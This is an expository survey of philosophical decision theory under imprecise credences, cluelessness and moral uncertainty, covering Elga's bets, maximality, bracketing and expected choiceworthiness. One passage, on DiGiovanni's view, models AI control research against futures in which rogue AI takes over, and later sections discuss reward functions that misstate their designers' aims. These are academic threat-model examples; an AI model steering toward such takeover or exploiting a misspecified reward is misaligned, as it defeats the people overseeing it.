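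Oddly, the order of the offers matters. If the bookmaker offered bet B first, the agent would have to take B instead of A. Sud also considers a case in which the agent's twin sister, who has the same credences and cares only about the agent's money, decides about bet B. The rule then permits the agent to refuse A, although the money at stake is the same. Sud replies that it can matter whether a later choice will be one's own, and adds that refusing a bet in this case does not seem irrational.

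The more serious problem arises when the agent has three options at a time. In a game that Sud invented to repair Elga's argument, a contestant picks one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6, and receives the total from both. He knows nothing about a proposition q, so his credence in it spans the whole range from 0 to 1. Each cell lists the amount he gets if q is true, then the amount he gets if q is false.

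| First door | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

At the second stage, door 4 is best if q is likely, door 5 if q is unlikely, and door 6 if its probability is in between, so E-admissibility permits all three. But whichever door he chooses first, one of these permitted choices gives him less in total than another pair of doors would have, whether q is true or false. Door 5 after door 1 or door 3 gives him less than doors 2 and 6 would have, and door 4 after door 2 gives him less than doors 1 and 6 would have.

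An agent who uses Γ-maximin and looks ahead picks door 3 and then door 6, which guarantees $9. Sud's game therefore restores Elga's argument against permissive rules, but not against Γ-maximin.

### Mahtani's repair

Mahtani argues that backward induction fails even for Γ-maximin, because people with imprecise credences usually cannot predict their own bets. Suppose someone can pay 45 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. She may buy it, but she could easily have refused with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares her to someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. A person with a precise credence of 0.5 wavers like this only when the price is exactly 50 cents, while a person with an imprecise credence wavers over a range of prices.

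Mahtani concludes that an acceptable rule must leave room for this instability and still explain why it is irrational to refuse both of Elga's bets. Γ-maximin and the midpoint rule fail because they settle what the agent will do. The narrowing proposal fails because betting can also be unstable over time. If a bookmaker's slips blow away and he repeats his offers five minutes later, someone who had bought a ticket for 51 cents might refuse one for 50 cents. If her first purchase had narrowed her credence to at least 0.51, refusing the cheaper ticket would be irrational. The planning and sequence proposals can meet Mahtani's requirement if they cover only some series of choices, including Elga's bets, but they still conflict with premise 4.

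Mahtani's objection is more convincing as a description of most people than as a limit on what a rational agent could do. Someone who consistently follows Γ-maximin can predict her own bets. Her credence may still be imprecise, and her refusal to either buy or sell a ticket at 45 cents would suggest that it is. Mahtani herself calls unstable betting a typical but not necessary sign of imprecise credences.

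The instability is also a problem for Elga's argument. If having precise credences guarantees stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense in which refusing both bets would be stupid. If it doesn't guarantee stable betting, then having precise credences doesn't explain why sensible people take at least one of the bets.

### Acting on one probability without believing it

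Moss rejects premise 2, that credences and utilities alone determine what an agent may do. On her view, as Lennertz (2022) explains it in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, a person with an imprecise credence acts by identifying with one precise credence in her range. Someone with a credence from 0.1 to 0.8 might refuse bet A by identifying with 0.7, but at 0.7 bet B is worth taking. To refuse B as well, she would have to switch within moments to a number below 0.4. Moss thinks people can rarely change their minds so quickly and easily, so refusing both bets is usually irrational.

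Moss does not think it is always irrational, and therefore also denies premise 1 as a general principle. In her example, a woman's elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city, and an expert will soon recommend whichever home would make the mother happier. The woman concludes that her mother will probably be happier with her. A friend offers her 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, but she refuses, keeping the tickets for her mother. By the next morning she has second thoughts, despite having no new evidence. Another friend offers her six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, but she refuses again, keeping the miles for visiting her mother at her sister's. Making both trades would have left her one ticket better off, but Moss thinks each refusal was rational, even if the woman knew that both offers were coming.

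Moss says little about what identifying with a credence involves. Lennertz proposes that it means accepting that the proposition has a particular probability. To accept something is to take it for granted for some purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that the client is innocent without believing it. Someone planning a building project may accept that every cost will be at the top of the estimated range. Acceptance closely resembles the reliance that Alonso attributes to the man planning his weekend in New York.

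On this account, an agent with an imprecise credence needs no special decision rule. She should act on what she rationally accepts, as people do in other situations, and can maximise expected utility using the probability she accepts. Lennertz is less sure than Moss that rapid switching is impossible, but thinks it would be irrational, because someone who kept changing what she accepted could not deliberate or finish what she started.

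The accepted probability may even lie outside the agent's range. Suppose a man's credence that his keys are in his office ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, but his partner will help him search only if they treat the probability as 0.25. If he needs the help, it may be rational for him to accept that figure for the purposes of the search.

Acceptance avoids Elga's objection to the narrowing proposal. A woman who puts on a poncho may accept for the moment that rain is likely, but her credence in rain stays the same, so she has not changed her opinion without evidence. Acceptance is also compatible with the instability Mahtani describes, since a person may accept different probabilities on different occasions. But Elga could object that Sally cares only about money, and what she accepts makes no difference to how much she can win. Lennertz's account works only if a state of mind other than belief or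 desire can affect what it is rational to do.

The account also doesn't specify which probability a person should accept or how long she should keep to it. Two bets a minute apart clearly belong to one decision, but it is less clear whether a farmer who buys seed in March and insurance in May must rely on the same probability of rain for both.

### Credences as vague

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, keeps the standard rule that an agent should maximise expected utility using her credences. He treats imprecision as a kind of vagueness. Just as it can be vague who counts as tall, it can be vague which number is a person's credence. A claim about what her credence requires is definitely true only if it holds for every number in her range.

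If an agent's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, it is vague whether the agent may refuse bet A, because refusing is best for some numbers in the range and not for others. The same is true of bet B. But refusing both bets is not best for any number, so an agent who refuses both has definitely made a mistake, although there is no fact about which refusal was the mistake.

Even after refusing bet A, Sally is not definitely required to take bet B. If her credence is below 0.4, refusing A was already a mistake and taking B would be another. So it is vague whether she should take B, just as it would be if she had never been offered A. Roberts therefore denies premise 5, because he condemns refusing both bets without treating her two situations differently.

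An agent who takes at least one bet avoids a definite mistake, since each way of doing so is best for some number in her range. But if she has already refused A, Roberts's account gives no definite answer about whether to take B. He accepts this as a drawback of the view.

### Choosing a rule before the bets arrive

A rule that does badly in one carefully chosen series of bets may do well elsewhere. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, therefore proposes a more general test. Suppose a person has to choose a decision theory before she knows which decisions she will face. A theory recommends itself if, applied to this choice, it permits her to choose it. Otherwise it undermines itself. Pettigrew argues that a theory that undermines itself cannot be correct, because the correct theory would then forbid its own use.

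Expected utility theory passes the test. Nearly all the theories for imprecise credences that Pettigrew examines fail it, although many theories for agents with no probabilities pass. A theory can pass without being correct, since a theory that permits every option also recommends itself.

A rule can undermine itself if a plan made in advance does better than waiting to apply the rule, as with the farmer who expects an offer of one of two improved crops. The same happens with Elga's bets if a fair coin determines which one the bookmaker offers. An agent who plans to take whichever bet he offers has an expected utility of 0.5 × (15 − 25p) + 0.5 × (25p − 10) = 2.5, whatever p is. Γ-maximin, applied in advance, therefore selects the plan of taking the bet, as an expected utility maximiser with a credence of 0.5 would do. But an agent who waits for the offer and then applies Γ-maximin will refuse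 either bet and get nothing. E-admissibility, applied in advance, forbids a plan to refuse whichever bet is offered, but permits the agent to refuse either bet once it has been offered.

The agent can benefit from the plan only if she carries it out. When the coin selects bet A, its lowest expected utility is again −5, and she needs a reason to take it that she would not have had without the plan. Defenders of planning or acceptance can offer such a reason, but anyone who agrees with Elga about Sally cannot.

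None of these arguments shows that agents with imprecise credences cannot act. The agent who refuses both bets has made two choices, and permissive rules allow her to make others. Elga's bets show that she can act badly over time if she applies a permissive rule to each choice in isolation, and Sud's game shows that looking ahead does not always prevent this. But an agent who uses Γ-maximin with foresight takes both bets, and an agent who keeps to a single accepted probability throughout the offers may also take both. To act well over time, an agent may need to predict her choices or keep to a plan, but Elga has not shown that she needs a precise credence.

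## When imprecision is so wide that almost every act is permitted

Decision rules for imprecise credences nearly always permit at least one act, but a rule can do this by permitting almost every act. Maximality excludes an act only when every probability function in the credal set favours the same rival over it, so adding functions to the set can never make the rule stricter. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible over the whole future may have a credal set so large that maximality excludes hardly anything.

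### Cluelessness about distant effects

The philosopher James Lenman raised the underlying problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) explain his argument, many acts affect which people will exist, and therefore everything those people and their descendants do. Nobody can trace these effects, and the foreseeable consequences are tiny by comparison. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) recounts a report that a priest, Johann Kühberger, had as a child saved another boy, who he said was Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

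In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues against dismissing an act's distant effects. She rejects some philosophers' view that these effects fade like ripples on a pond. Stopping to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive. She also rejects the view that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, their total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance that helping the woman will turn out for the best is therefore close to even.

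Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues against Lenman, on statistical grounds, that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. Greaves's reply appeals to expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If a person gives the two stories equal credence, they cancel exactly in the expected value calculation, although the actual effects will not.

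Lenman objects that the principle of treating possibilities as equally likely gives conflicting answers. A book from an unseen shelf has a one-half chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a smaller chance if each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves accepts that the principle fails in general, but thinks the two stories about the dictator are similar enough to deserve equal credence.

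She finds a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness, where people have different kinds of reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, the arguments that the world has too many people do not mirror the arguments that it has too few, so nothing justifies giving the two conclusions equal credence.

### Malaria nets and wishes

Mogensen applies this problem to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children, at an average of about $7,500 each. The nets seem clearly better if one counts only the children who receive help.

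But saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which happens. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this chance by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, increasing the chance of extinction by one in ten quadrillion would cancel out the value of saving one life.

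Mogensen concludes that a reasonable donor's credal set should include at least one function under which granting the wish has the higher expected value. He admits that he cannot prove this and relies on the intuition that the evidence is too thin to exclude every such function. If he is right, maximality permits a donor who cares only about the overall good to give to either charity. Mogensen does not insist that maximality is correct. He is inclined to believe that the nets are the better choice, but he knows of no decision theory that supports this belief without understating people's uncertainty.

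E-admissibility gives the same verdict if these are the only two charities, but it may be stricter when there are more. Suppose the nets do harm under some function by increasing the population. Under that function, a family-planning charity might do more good than either nets or wishes. If every function favours some other charity over wishes, E-admissibility forbids granting the wish. Maximality still permits it unless a single charity does better under every function. Mogensen is unsure whether suitable alternatives exist, since family planning might have bad side effects too.

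### Why a small benefit does not settle the choice

Suppose the expected effect of a donation, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −100 to 120 across the credal set. The donor then learns that the donation is also guaranteed to bring a benefit of 1, which raises its expected effect by 1 under every credence function in the set.

| Donor's view of the donation | Expected effect | With the added benefit | Does maximality now exclude doing nothing? |
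|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | −100 to 120 | −99 to 121 | No |
| Exactly as good as doing nothing | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Any improvement to one of two tied options, however small, breaks the tie. But the donor with imprecise credences would need a guaranteed benefit of more than 100 before maximality required her to donate. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The farmer with an imprecise credence in rain showed it when a slightly better crop did not settle his choice. A benefit of 1 still matters if the donor can make the same donation with or without it, because the improved version is better by 1 under every function, and maximality excludes the other.

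*Should you go with your best guess?* extends the point to new evidence. Someone unsure whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm might give some weight to an open letter calling for one, which nearly 34,000 people signed. If the number of signatures rises to 40,000, she should update every probability function in her set slightly in favour of a pause, but she may still be unable to say whether net good or net harm is more likely. DiGiovanni infers that research can be futile if it resolves only the easier parts of such a question.

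A plan made in advance can still make use of small pieces of evidence. Suppose a friend will give $1,000 to a cause unless his adviser tells him to give $2,000 or nothing. The value of each $1,000, v, could be anything from −100 to 100. The adviser is about to learn a fact that is equally likely to raise v by 1 or lower it by 1. If she stays silent whatever she learns, the expected value is v. If she advises him to give $2,000 after good news and nothing after bad news, the expected value is 0.5 × 2(v + 1) = v + 1. The second plan is better whatever v is, so maximality forbids planning to stay silent. Defenders of wide credences answer that real research and advice have unpredictable side effects, and that the chances of good and bad news may be imprecise too.

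Greaves thinks cluelessness also feels different from a tie. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. Most people would happily pick one, yet many would-be donors feel deeply uneasy about choosing when they cannot weigh the long-run effects. Greaves argues that maximality does not explain this unease, because it permits both options, just as it would in a tie. A stricter rule, which permits an act only if no rival beats it under any credence function, would forbid both. She finds it more promising to say there is no fact about whether either option is permissible. But she adds that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children can involve the same kind of conflict, and most people make such choices without much distress. The donors' unease may therefore have another source.

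### DiGiovanni's case for very wide ranges

How much maximality permits depends on how imprecise a person's credences should be. DiGiovanni argues that someone who wants to judge an act by its effects on everyone, however distant, should have extremely imprecise credences. People can describe the far future only in coarse terms. The description "AI systems with bad aims take over", for instance, covers many possible futures, some much worse than others.

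He begins with a list of such descriptions and a catch-all for everything nobody has thought of. He then divides each description into more specific versions and gives each a value. Because the evidence does not determine how likely the versions are, he represents their probabilities with a credal set, which gives each act a range of expected values.

One of his examples is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad aims. The table gives two of his calculations, which differ only in the value of a future controlled by benevolent humans.

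| Future | Change in probability due to the research | Value in the first calculation | Value in the second calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

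In other calculations, the research makes a takeover more likely, for example by making companies complacent or speeding up the development of more capable systems.

The catch-all widens the range further. People notice the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they know about are not a random sample. The ones they have missed might be better or worse on the whole, and DiGiovanni sees no way to estimate the difference.

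A natural response is to average the functions, giving more weight to those that seem more plausible. DiGiovanni replies that the same conflicting considerations make these weights indeterminate too.

His figures are rough guesses. They show how easily an estimate can change sign, but not that a reasonable person must take every value in his ranges seriously. The philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author draw narrower boundaries. They doubt that any reasonable credal set includes a credence function on which each $100 spent reducing the risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives.

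### Permission to act and reasons to choose

A donor with very wide credences may buy nets, grant a wish or keep her money, and she can pick one without judging it best. But her concern for the overall good gives her no reason to choose one over another. If she buys nets, that concern explains at most why she did not do something worse under every probability function.

DiGiovanni suggests that she choose among the permissible options for other moral reasons. She might think people have a duty to stop atrocities happening now, which he thinks would favour work against factory farming. She might also give more weight to rules against lying or causing harm. These reasons can guide her only if they do not depend on the total consequences. A duty to prevent atrocities in the far future would not help if, for all she could tell, her efforts were as likely to cause them as to prevent them.

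She could also deliberate further about how to make decisions. DiGiovanni quotes a writer who imagines sitting down to play poker without knowing the rules or what a card game is. A sensible person would ask about the rules before assigning probabilities to winning. Deliberating first is good advice when she can wait, but she may still be clueless when she has to choose, and the time she spends deliberating also has long-run effects.

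DiGiovanni raises minimax regret only as a possibility to investigate. Under the version for credal sets, she should make the donation with an expected effect between −100 and 120, because donating could fall short of doing nothing by up to 100, while doing nothing could fall short of donating by up to 120. If the range were −120 to 100, she should not donate. The rule therefore depends on exactly how far the range extends in each direction, which is what a clueless person is least able to say.

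### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Many people would choose the nets because they know that nets save children and have no idea what will happen in a thousand years. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into two decision rules in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Their main example includes two children and future generations, whose fortunes depend on whether the world runs out of resources.

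| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future generations if resources run out | Future generations if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but between 0.2 and 0.8 if she buys nets. (Kollin and colleagues start the second range at 0.3, but then granting the wish would be at least as good for future generations under every probability function, so their rule would not set those generations aside.) Granting the wish has a total expected value of 6, while the value of buying nets ranges from −60 to 30, so maximality permits both.

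Bottom-up bracketing considers the beneficiaries one at a time and sets aside anyone for whom an option is better on some credences in the set and worse on others. Here it sets aside future generations, so the donor compares the totals for the two children, 10 and 1, and buys the nets.

This rule can fail badly when uncertainty about how each person will fare hides certainty about how the group will fare. Suppose someone must choose between two plans that affect Ann, Ben and Cara, and has no idea whether the season will be wet or dry.

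| Plan | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
| Second plan | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

Ben and Cara might each do better under either plan, so bottom-up bracketing ignores their interests and selects the first plan because it is better for Ann. Yet the second plan produces a total of 20, compared with 11 under the first, whatever the weather. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) treats the rule as a person-centred response to cluelessness. Someone who cares more about what she owes to each individual than about totals might accept the first plan, since Ann is the only person she can be confident of benefiting.

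Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups for which the comparison is settled. In this case the group is all three people, so the rule selects the second plan. For the donation, the group is the two children, so the donor again buys the nets. But sometimes several such groups favour different options, and then this rule doesn't settle the choice either.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In the following example, the long-run effects fall on future people and the near-term benefits go to present people.

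| Plan | Near-term benefit | Expected long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −100 to 120 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 5 more than A under every function |

Bracketing ranks A above B, and B above C, because it sets aside the long-run effects in both comparisons. But it ranks C above A, because the long-run difference is a definite 5, which outweighs the near-term loss of 2. Kollin and colleagues develop a version for sequences of choices that prevents an agent from trading around such a circle and ending up worse off. For a single choice, they consider a rule that permits all three options in a circle. Here it would permit A, which maximality excludes because C is better than A by 3 under every function.

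The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more basic objection to principles of this kind. If two options are equally good for future people, a benefit to a present child breaks the tie, but if they are incomparable for future people, the child's benefit need not decide the matter, because incomparability is insensitive to small improvements. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a particular way of weighing reasons, whereas on their view an unsettled comparison provides no reason for either option. Their main argument for this view is that it gives the intuitive answer about the nets.

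### Criticisms of maximality in 2026

Other critics want to replace maximality rather than supplement it. A 2026 objection is that looking for a single function that reverses a comparison resembles motivated reasoning, because it ignores how plausible that function is compared with the rest. Defenders answer that a function belongs in the credal set only if the evidence favors no other function over it.

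The same critic complains that maximality discards information. Suppose someone's credence that a pause in AI development would reduce risk runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and the possible gain and loss are equal. Maximality permits her to support or oppose the pause, so the critic says she might as well have a credence of exactly 0.5. But with a credence of 0.5 the options would be tied, and any small benefit would break the tie. The range also affects how she responds to evidence. Evidence 1.3 times as likely if a pause reduces risk as if it does not would raise the lower end above 0.5, but bringing the upper end below 0.5 would take evidence almost twice as likely if a pause does not reduce risk as if it does.

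A second proposal from 2026 is that options can be justified to different degrees. Its author imagines an act whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a group of people from being tortured for life. Maximality permits a bystander to do nothing, but it would require the act if a tiny piece of evidence moved the lower end of the range just above zero. This is a serious objection to maximality, especially if the ends of the range are vague, because the verdict would depend on a boundary that nobody can locate.

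In its simplest form, the alternative compares an act with doing nothing by the formula:

degree of justification = (lowest expected effect + highest expected effect) ÷ (highest − lowest)

This applies when the range includes both positive and negative values. A degree of 1 means the act is better under every function, and −1 means worse under every function. The donation with a range from −100 to 120 has a degree of 20 ÷ 220, or about 0.09. Adding a benefit of 1 raises this to 0.1, and small improvements always raise the degree. For a range from −1 to 100, the degree is 0.98.

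One extension of the formula compares two acts by the midpoints of their ranges of expected value. Oddly, adding the same background event to both acts can then reverse their ranking. Suppose a credal set has four extreme functions, under which act A has expected values of 1, −1, −1 and −1, and act B has 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 for A and −1 for B, so A is better justified. If a background event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 under the four functions is added to both, A's values become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B's become −1, −1, 1 and −1. The midpoints are now −1 for A and 0 for B, so B is better justified, although the difference between the acts has not changed under any function. The proposal's author replies that uncertainty about the total may properly depend on the background, and that other measures of degree might avoid the reversal.

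The author recommends doing research to improve people's estimates, and saving money and training people for whatever turns out to be worthwhile. Defenders of maximality object that these strategies also have large unintended effects. If someone cannot tell whether the good or the bad end of a range is further from zero, she cannot tell whether the degree is positive or negative.

### Whether the fault lies in the aim

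Some philosophers think the verdict about the two charities is enough to refute the view that leads to it. Richard Chappell objects that, by the same reasoning, a benevolent person might just as well support an imaginary For Malaria Foundation. He takes this as a reason to reject severely imprecise beliefs. Mogensen's argument also assumes maximality, so someone who finds the conclusion absurd could reject that rule instead.

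DiGiovanni replies in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the problem may lie in the goal rather than in maximality. Maximality has sensible implications for ordinary goals. Someone who wants to avoid injury must use the pavement, because no plausible probability function makes wandering blindly along a road safer. Maximality permits almost everything only when the goal is the good of everyone who will ever live. He thinks it would be motivated reasoning to adopt narrower credences because one dislikes what wide ones permit.

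Critics doubt that ordinary goals can be separated neatly from very long-term ones. If people must allow for every strange possibility, such as living in a computer simulation whose rules they do not know, then perhaps the act does make the road safer according to some probability function in their set. If they may ignore such possibilities for ordinary goals, then maximality must stop yielding a firm verdict at some point as the goal widens from the next hour to the next million years. A defender can accept that this point is vague, since forecasts do not become worthless at a precise moment.

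DiGiovanni's reply helps a donor who cares about the child at risk of malaria as well as about the overall good. She has a reason to buy the net, because on every plausible probability function the child is at least as safe with it. A donor whose only aim is the overall good may still buy the net, but on DiGiovanni's view that aim gives her no more reason to buy it than to grant the wish.

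## Acting on a set of possible objectives

An agent can be unsure what to aim for, which is different from being unsure what its actions will bring about. A donor may know what she wants her gift to achieve but be unable to foresee its effects. A person may know exactly what would follow from breaking a promise, yet not know whether to judge the act by its results or as a breach of duty. A farm manager with vague instructions from an absent employer may not know whether to aim for income or for fertile soil. The same problem can arise for machines. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a machine using a reward function that scores what it does, and this function may not capture what they meant.

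All these agents face objective uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which utility function, reward function or moral theory to act on.

### What carries over, and what does not

The rules for imprecise credences still work if a set of utility functions replaces the credal set. Maximality then excludes an act only if a single rival has higher utility under every objective. Maximin selects the act with the highest worst-case utility across the objectives. The numbers in the farmer's table of crops can stay the same if the two columns represent two things the employer might want, instead of a wet and a dry season. The hardy crop, worth 8 in both columns, is again the maximin choice, and again no weighting of the columns makes it the best crop.

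Comparisons between the columns do not carry over as easily. A farmer with one objective values wet-season and dry-season harvests with the same utility function, so a change of unit multiplies every number in the table by the same factor. Two objectives have two utility functions, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit, so the manager can change the unit for soil without changing the unit for income.

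Suppose she must choose between acts X and Y. The last column scores them for soil again, in units a tenth of the size.

| Act | Income | Soil | Soil in smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 40 |

In the original units, maximin selects Y because Y's lowest score is 4 and X's is 2. Minimax regret selects X because X falls short of the better act by at most 2, while Y could fall short by 6. In the smaller units, X's lowest score is 10 and Y's is still 4, so maximin selects X. X could now fall short by 20 and Y by 6, so minimax regret selects Y. Changing the units reverses both selections, although the income and the soil are the same.

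Averaging has the same problem. If the manager gives each objective a credence of one half, X averages 6 and Y averages 4 in the original units, but in the smaller units X averages 15 and Y averages 22. Multiplying the soil scores by ten has the same effect on her choice as multiplying the odds that her employer cares about soil by ten.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, distinguish several kinds of comparison between theories. A level comparison concerns whether one act is as good under one theory as another act is under a second. A unit comparison concerns whether a gain under one theory is larger than a loss under another. To choose between X and Y, maximin requires level comparisons, while minimax regret and averaging require unit comparisons. Maximality compares acts only within each objective, so it requires neither kind and permits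 both X and Y whatever the units.

### Ways of fixing a common scale

One simple proposal gives the best available act a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0 under each objective. Suppose the manager can also leave the field bare, which scores 0 for both income and soil. X then gets 1 for income and 0.5 for soil, and Y gets 0.4 and 1, whatever units she started with. Maximin and minimax regret both select X.

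Now suppose she could also burn down the barn, which scores −20 for income and 0 for soil. Y's rescaled income score rises to 0.8 and both rules select Y, so adding an option she would never take has changed her choice. Rescaling also assumes that the stakes are equal under every objective. Szabo and colleagues object that large differences in stakes can be part of the theories themselves, as when international law prohibits torture whatever the consequences.

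A weaker assumption is that every objective's scores stay within fixed limits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward as unknown to the agent but always between −1 and 1. Two acts can then differ by at most 2 under any objective, so an objective with a credence of 0.01 can shift the difference between the acts' average scores by at most 0.02. But the limits do not fix the unit, because a reward function within them stays within them when divided by ten.

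Maximin also depends on where each scale has its zero, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design*. If the manager sets X's score to 0 under both objectives, Y scores −6 for income and 2 for soil, and maximin selects X. If she sets Y's scores to 0 instead, X scores 6 for income and −2 for soil, and maximin selects Y. Maximin selects the act whose scores are set to 0 unless the other act is better under every objective. It then works like Bewley's inertia, with the act at zero as the status quo.

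Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for a robot. If its starting position has the same value under every reward function, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Setting the value of its average behaviour in training to 0 makes it try to repeat that behaviour. The third method corrects each reward function for the total reward it offers across all possible paths. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

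People could also set an exchange rate between objectives directly. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers a rate between a population's total and average wellbeing. A rate that seems sensible today could fail if technology allowed a far larger population, because the total would then grow until the average hardly mattered. Eckersley finds the same problem in more complicated formulas, and in an imaginary parliament whose members vote on behalf of moral theories.

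### Expected choiceworthiness and high-stakes theories

The philosopher William MacAskill's rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory gives each act a score, its choiceworthiness, and the person chooses the act with the highest average:

expected choiceworthiness(act) = sum over theories of (credence in the theory × the act's score under it)

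Szabo and colleagues test the rule on an imaginary firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. A collapsed person in the room on the right will die unless the robot controls the flames. There is a 50 per cent chance that four residents are trapped behind a closed door on the left. The robot can attend to only one room before firefighters arrive in five minutes.

The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a version of utilitarianism, which favours the left room because the robot can expect to save two people there. It has a credence of 0.01 in a version of deontology, under which it has an absolute duty to save the person it can see in danger.

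| Room | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though the theory in which it has almost all its credence favors going left. With these scores, it would go right at any credence in deontology above about one in 9,000. But the result depends on the scale of the scores, and dividing the deontological ones by 10,000 would make the robot go left.

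Philosophers call this kind of domination fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and any set of acts, it is always possible to add new theories, with a total credence of at most k, that determine how the rule ranks the acts. They prove that expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical however small k is, because large enough differences between a theory's scores can outweigh its low credence. Maximin is too, because it does not use credences and a single very low score can decide the result.

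They propose two less fanatical rules. The first discards the highest and lowest scores for each act, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the share is 10 per cent, the robot discards the deontological scores and goes left. The second rule compares the acts' median scores, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical for any k below one half. But under this rule, any theory with a credence above one half determines every choice, so a robot 51 per cent confident in utilitarianism would ignore even the gravest duty.

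Some sensitivity to stakes seems right, since someone who is fairly sure that fish have no moral standing might still refuse to kill a million of them to save a few pounds. Szabo and colleagues therefore favour moderate trimming as a compromise. They assume that the theories share a scale, so their rules limit the influence of extreme scores but don't explain where the scores come from.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences in moral theories vary with the act being evaluated. In their example, a robot must choose between saving a patient and preserving a store of insulin that could save many people if a blockade continues. Because the robot cannot predict well whether the blockade will continue, they lower its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates preserving the insulin.

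Szabo and Modgil prove that when credences in moral theories vary between acts, a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, can rank one act below another that is worse under every theory. Suppose act A scores 10 under one theory and 2 under a second, while act B scores 9 and 1. If the credences are 0.1 and 0.9 for A but 0.9 and 0.1 for B, A's average is 2.8 and B's is 8.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it is necessarily a fault. But the robot's doubt about the blockade concerns outcomes, so it could represent that doubt with a range of probabilities for the blockade and leave its moral credences unchanged.

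### Uncertain orderings

Eckersley argues that machines making high-stakes decisions should not have a single utility function at all. His main evidence comes from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain attractive conditions. One such proof, by Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions, which can conflict as follows:

1. Some population of very happy, equally well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
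2. Making those happy people happier still and adding people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
3. If enough such people are added, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even if everyone's life in it is only slightly better than the added people's lives.
4. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier makes it better.

The last three conditions imply that the final population is better than the original happy one. But its members' lives may still be barely worth living, in which case the first condition implies that it is not better.

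Eckersley's first response is to use a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. He proves that a partial ordering can avoid such a cycle only if it leaves at least two of the pairs in the cycle unranked. If only one were unranked, the other comparisons would together imply a ranking for that pair.

His second response, an uncertain ordering, gives a probability that one option is better than another. He proves that in a cycle of n conditions, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, because every complete ranking violates at least one condition and so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one of the four conditions above must therefore have a probability of one quarter or more of being violated.

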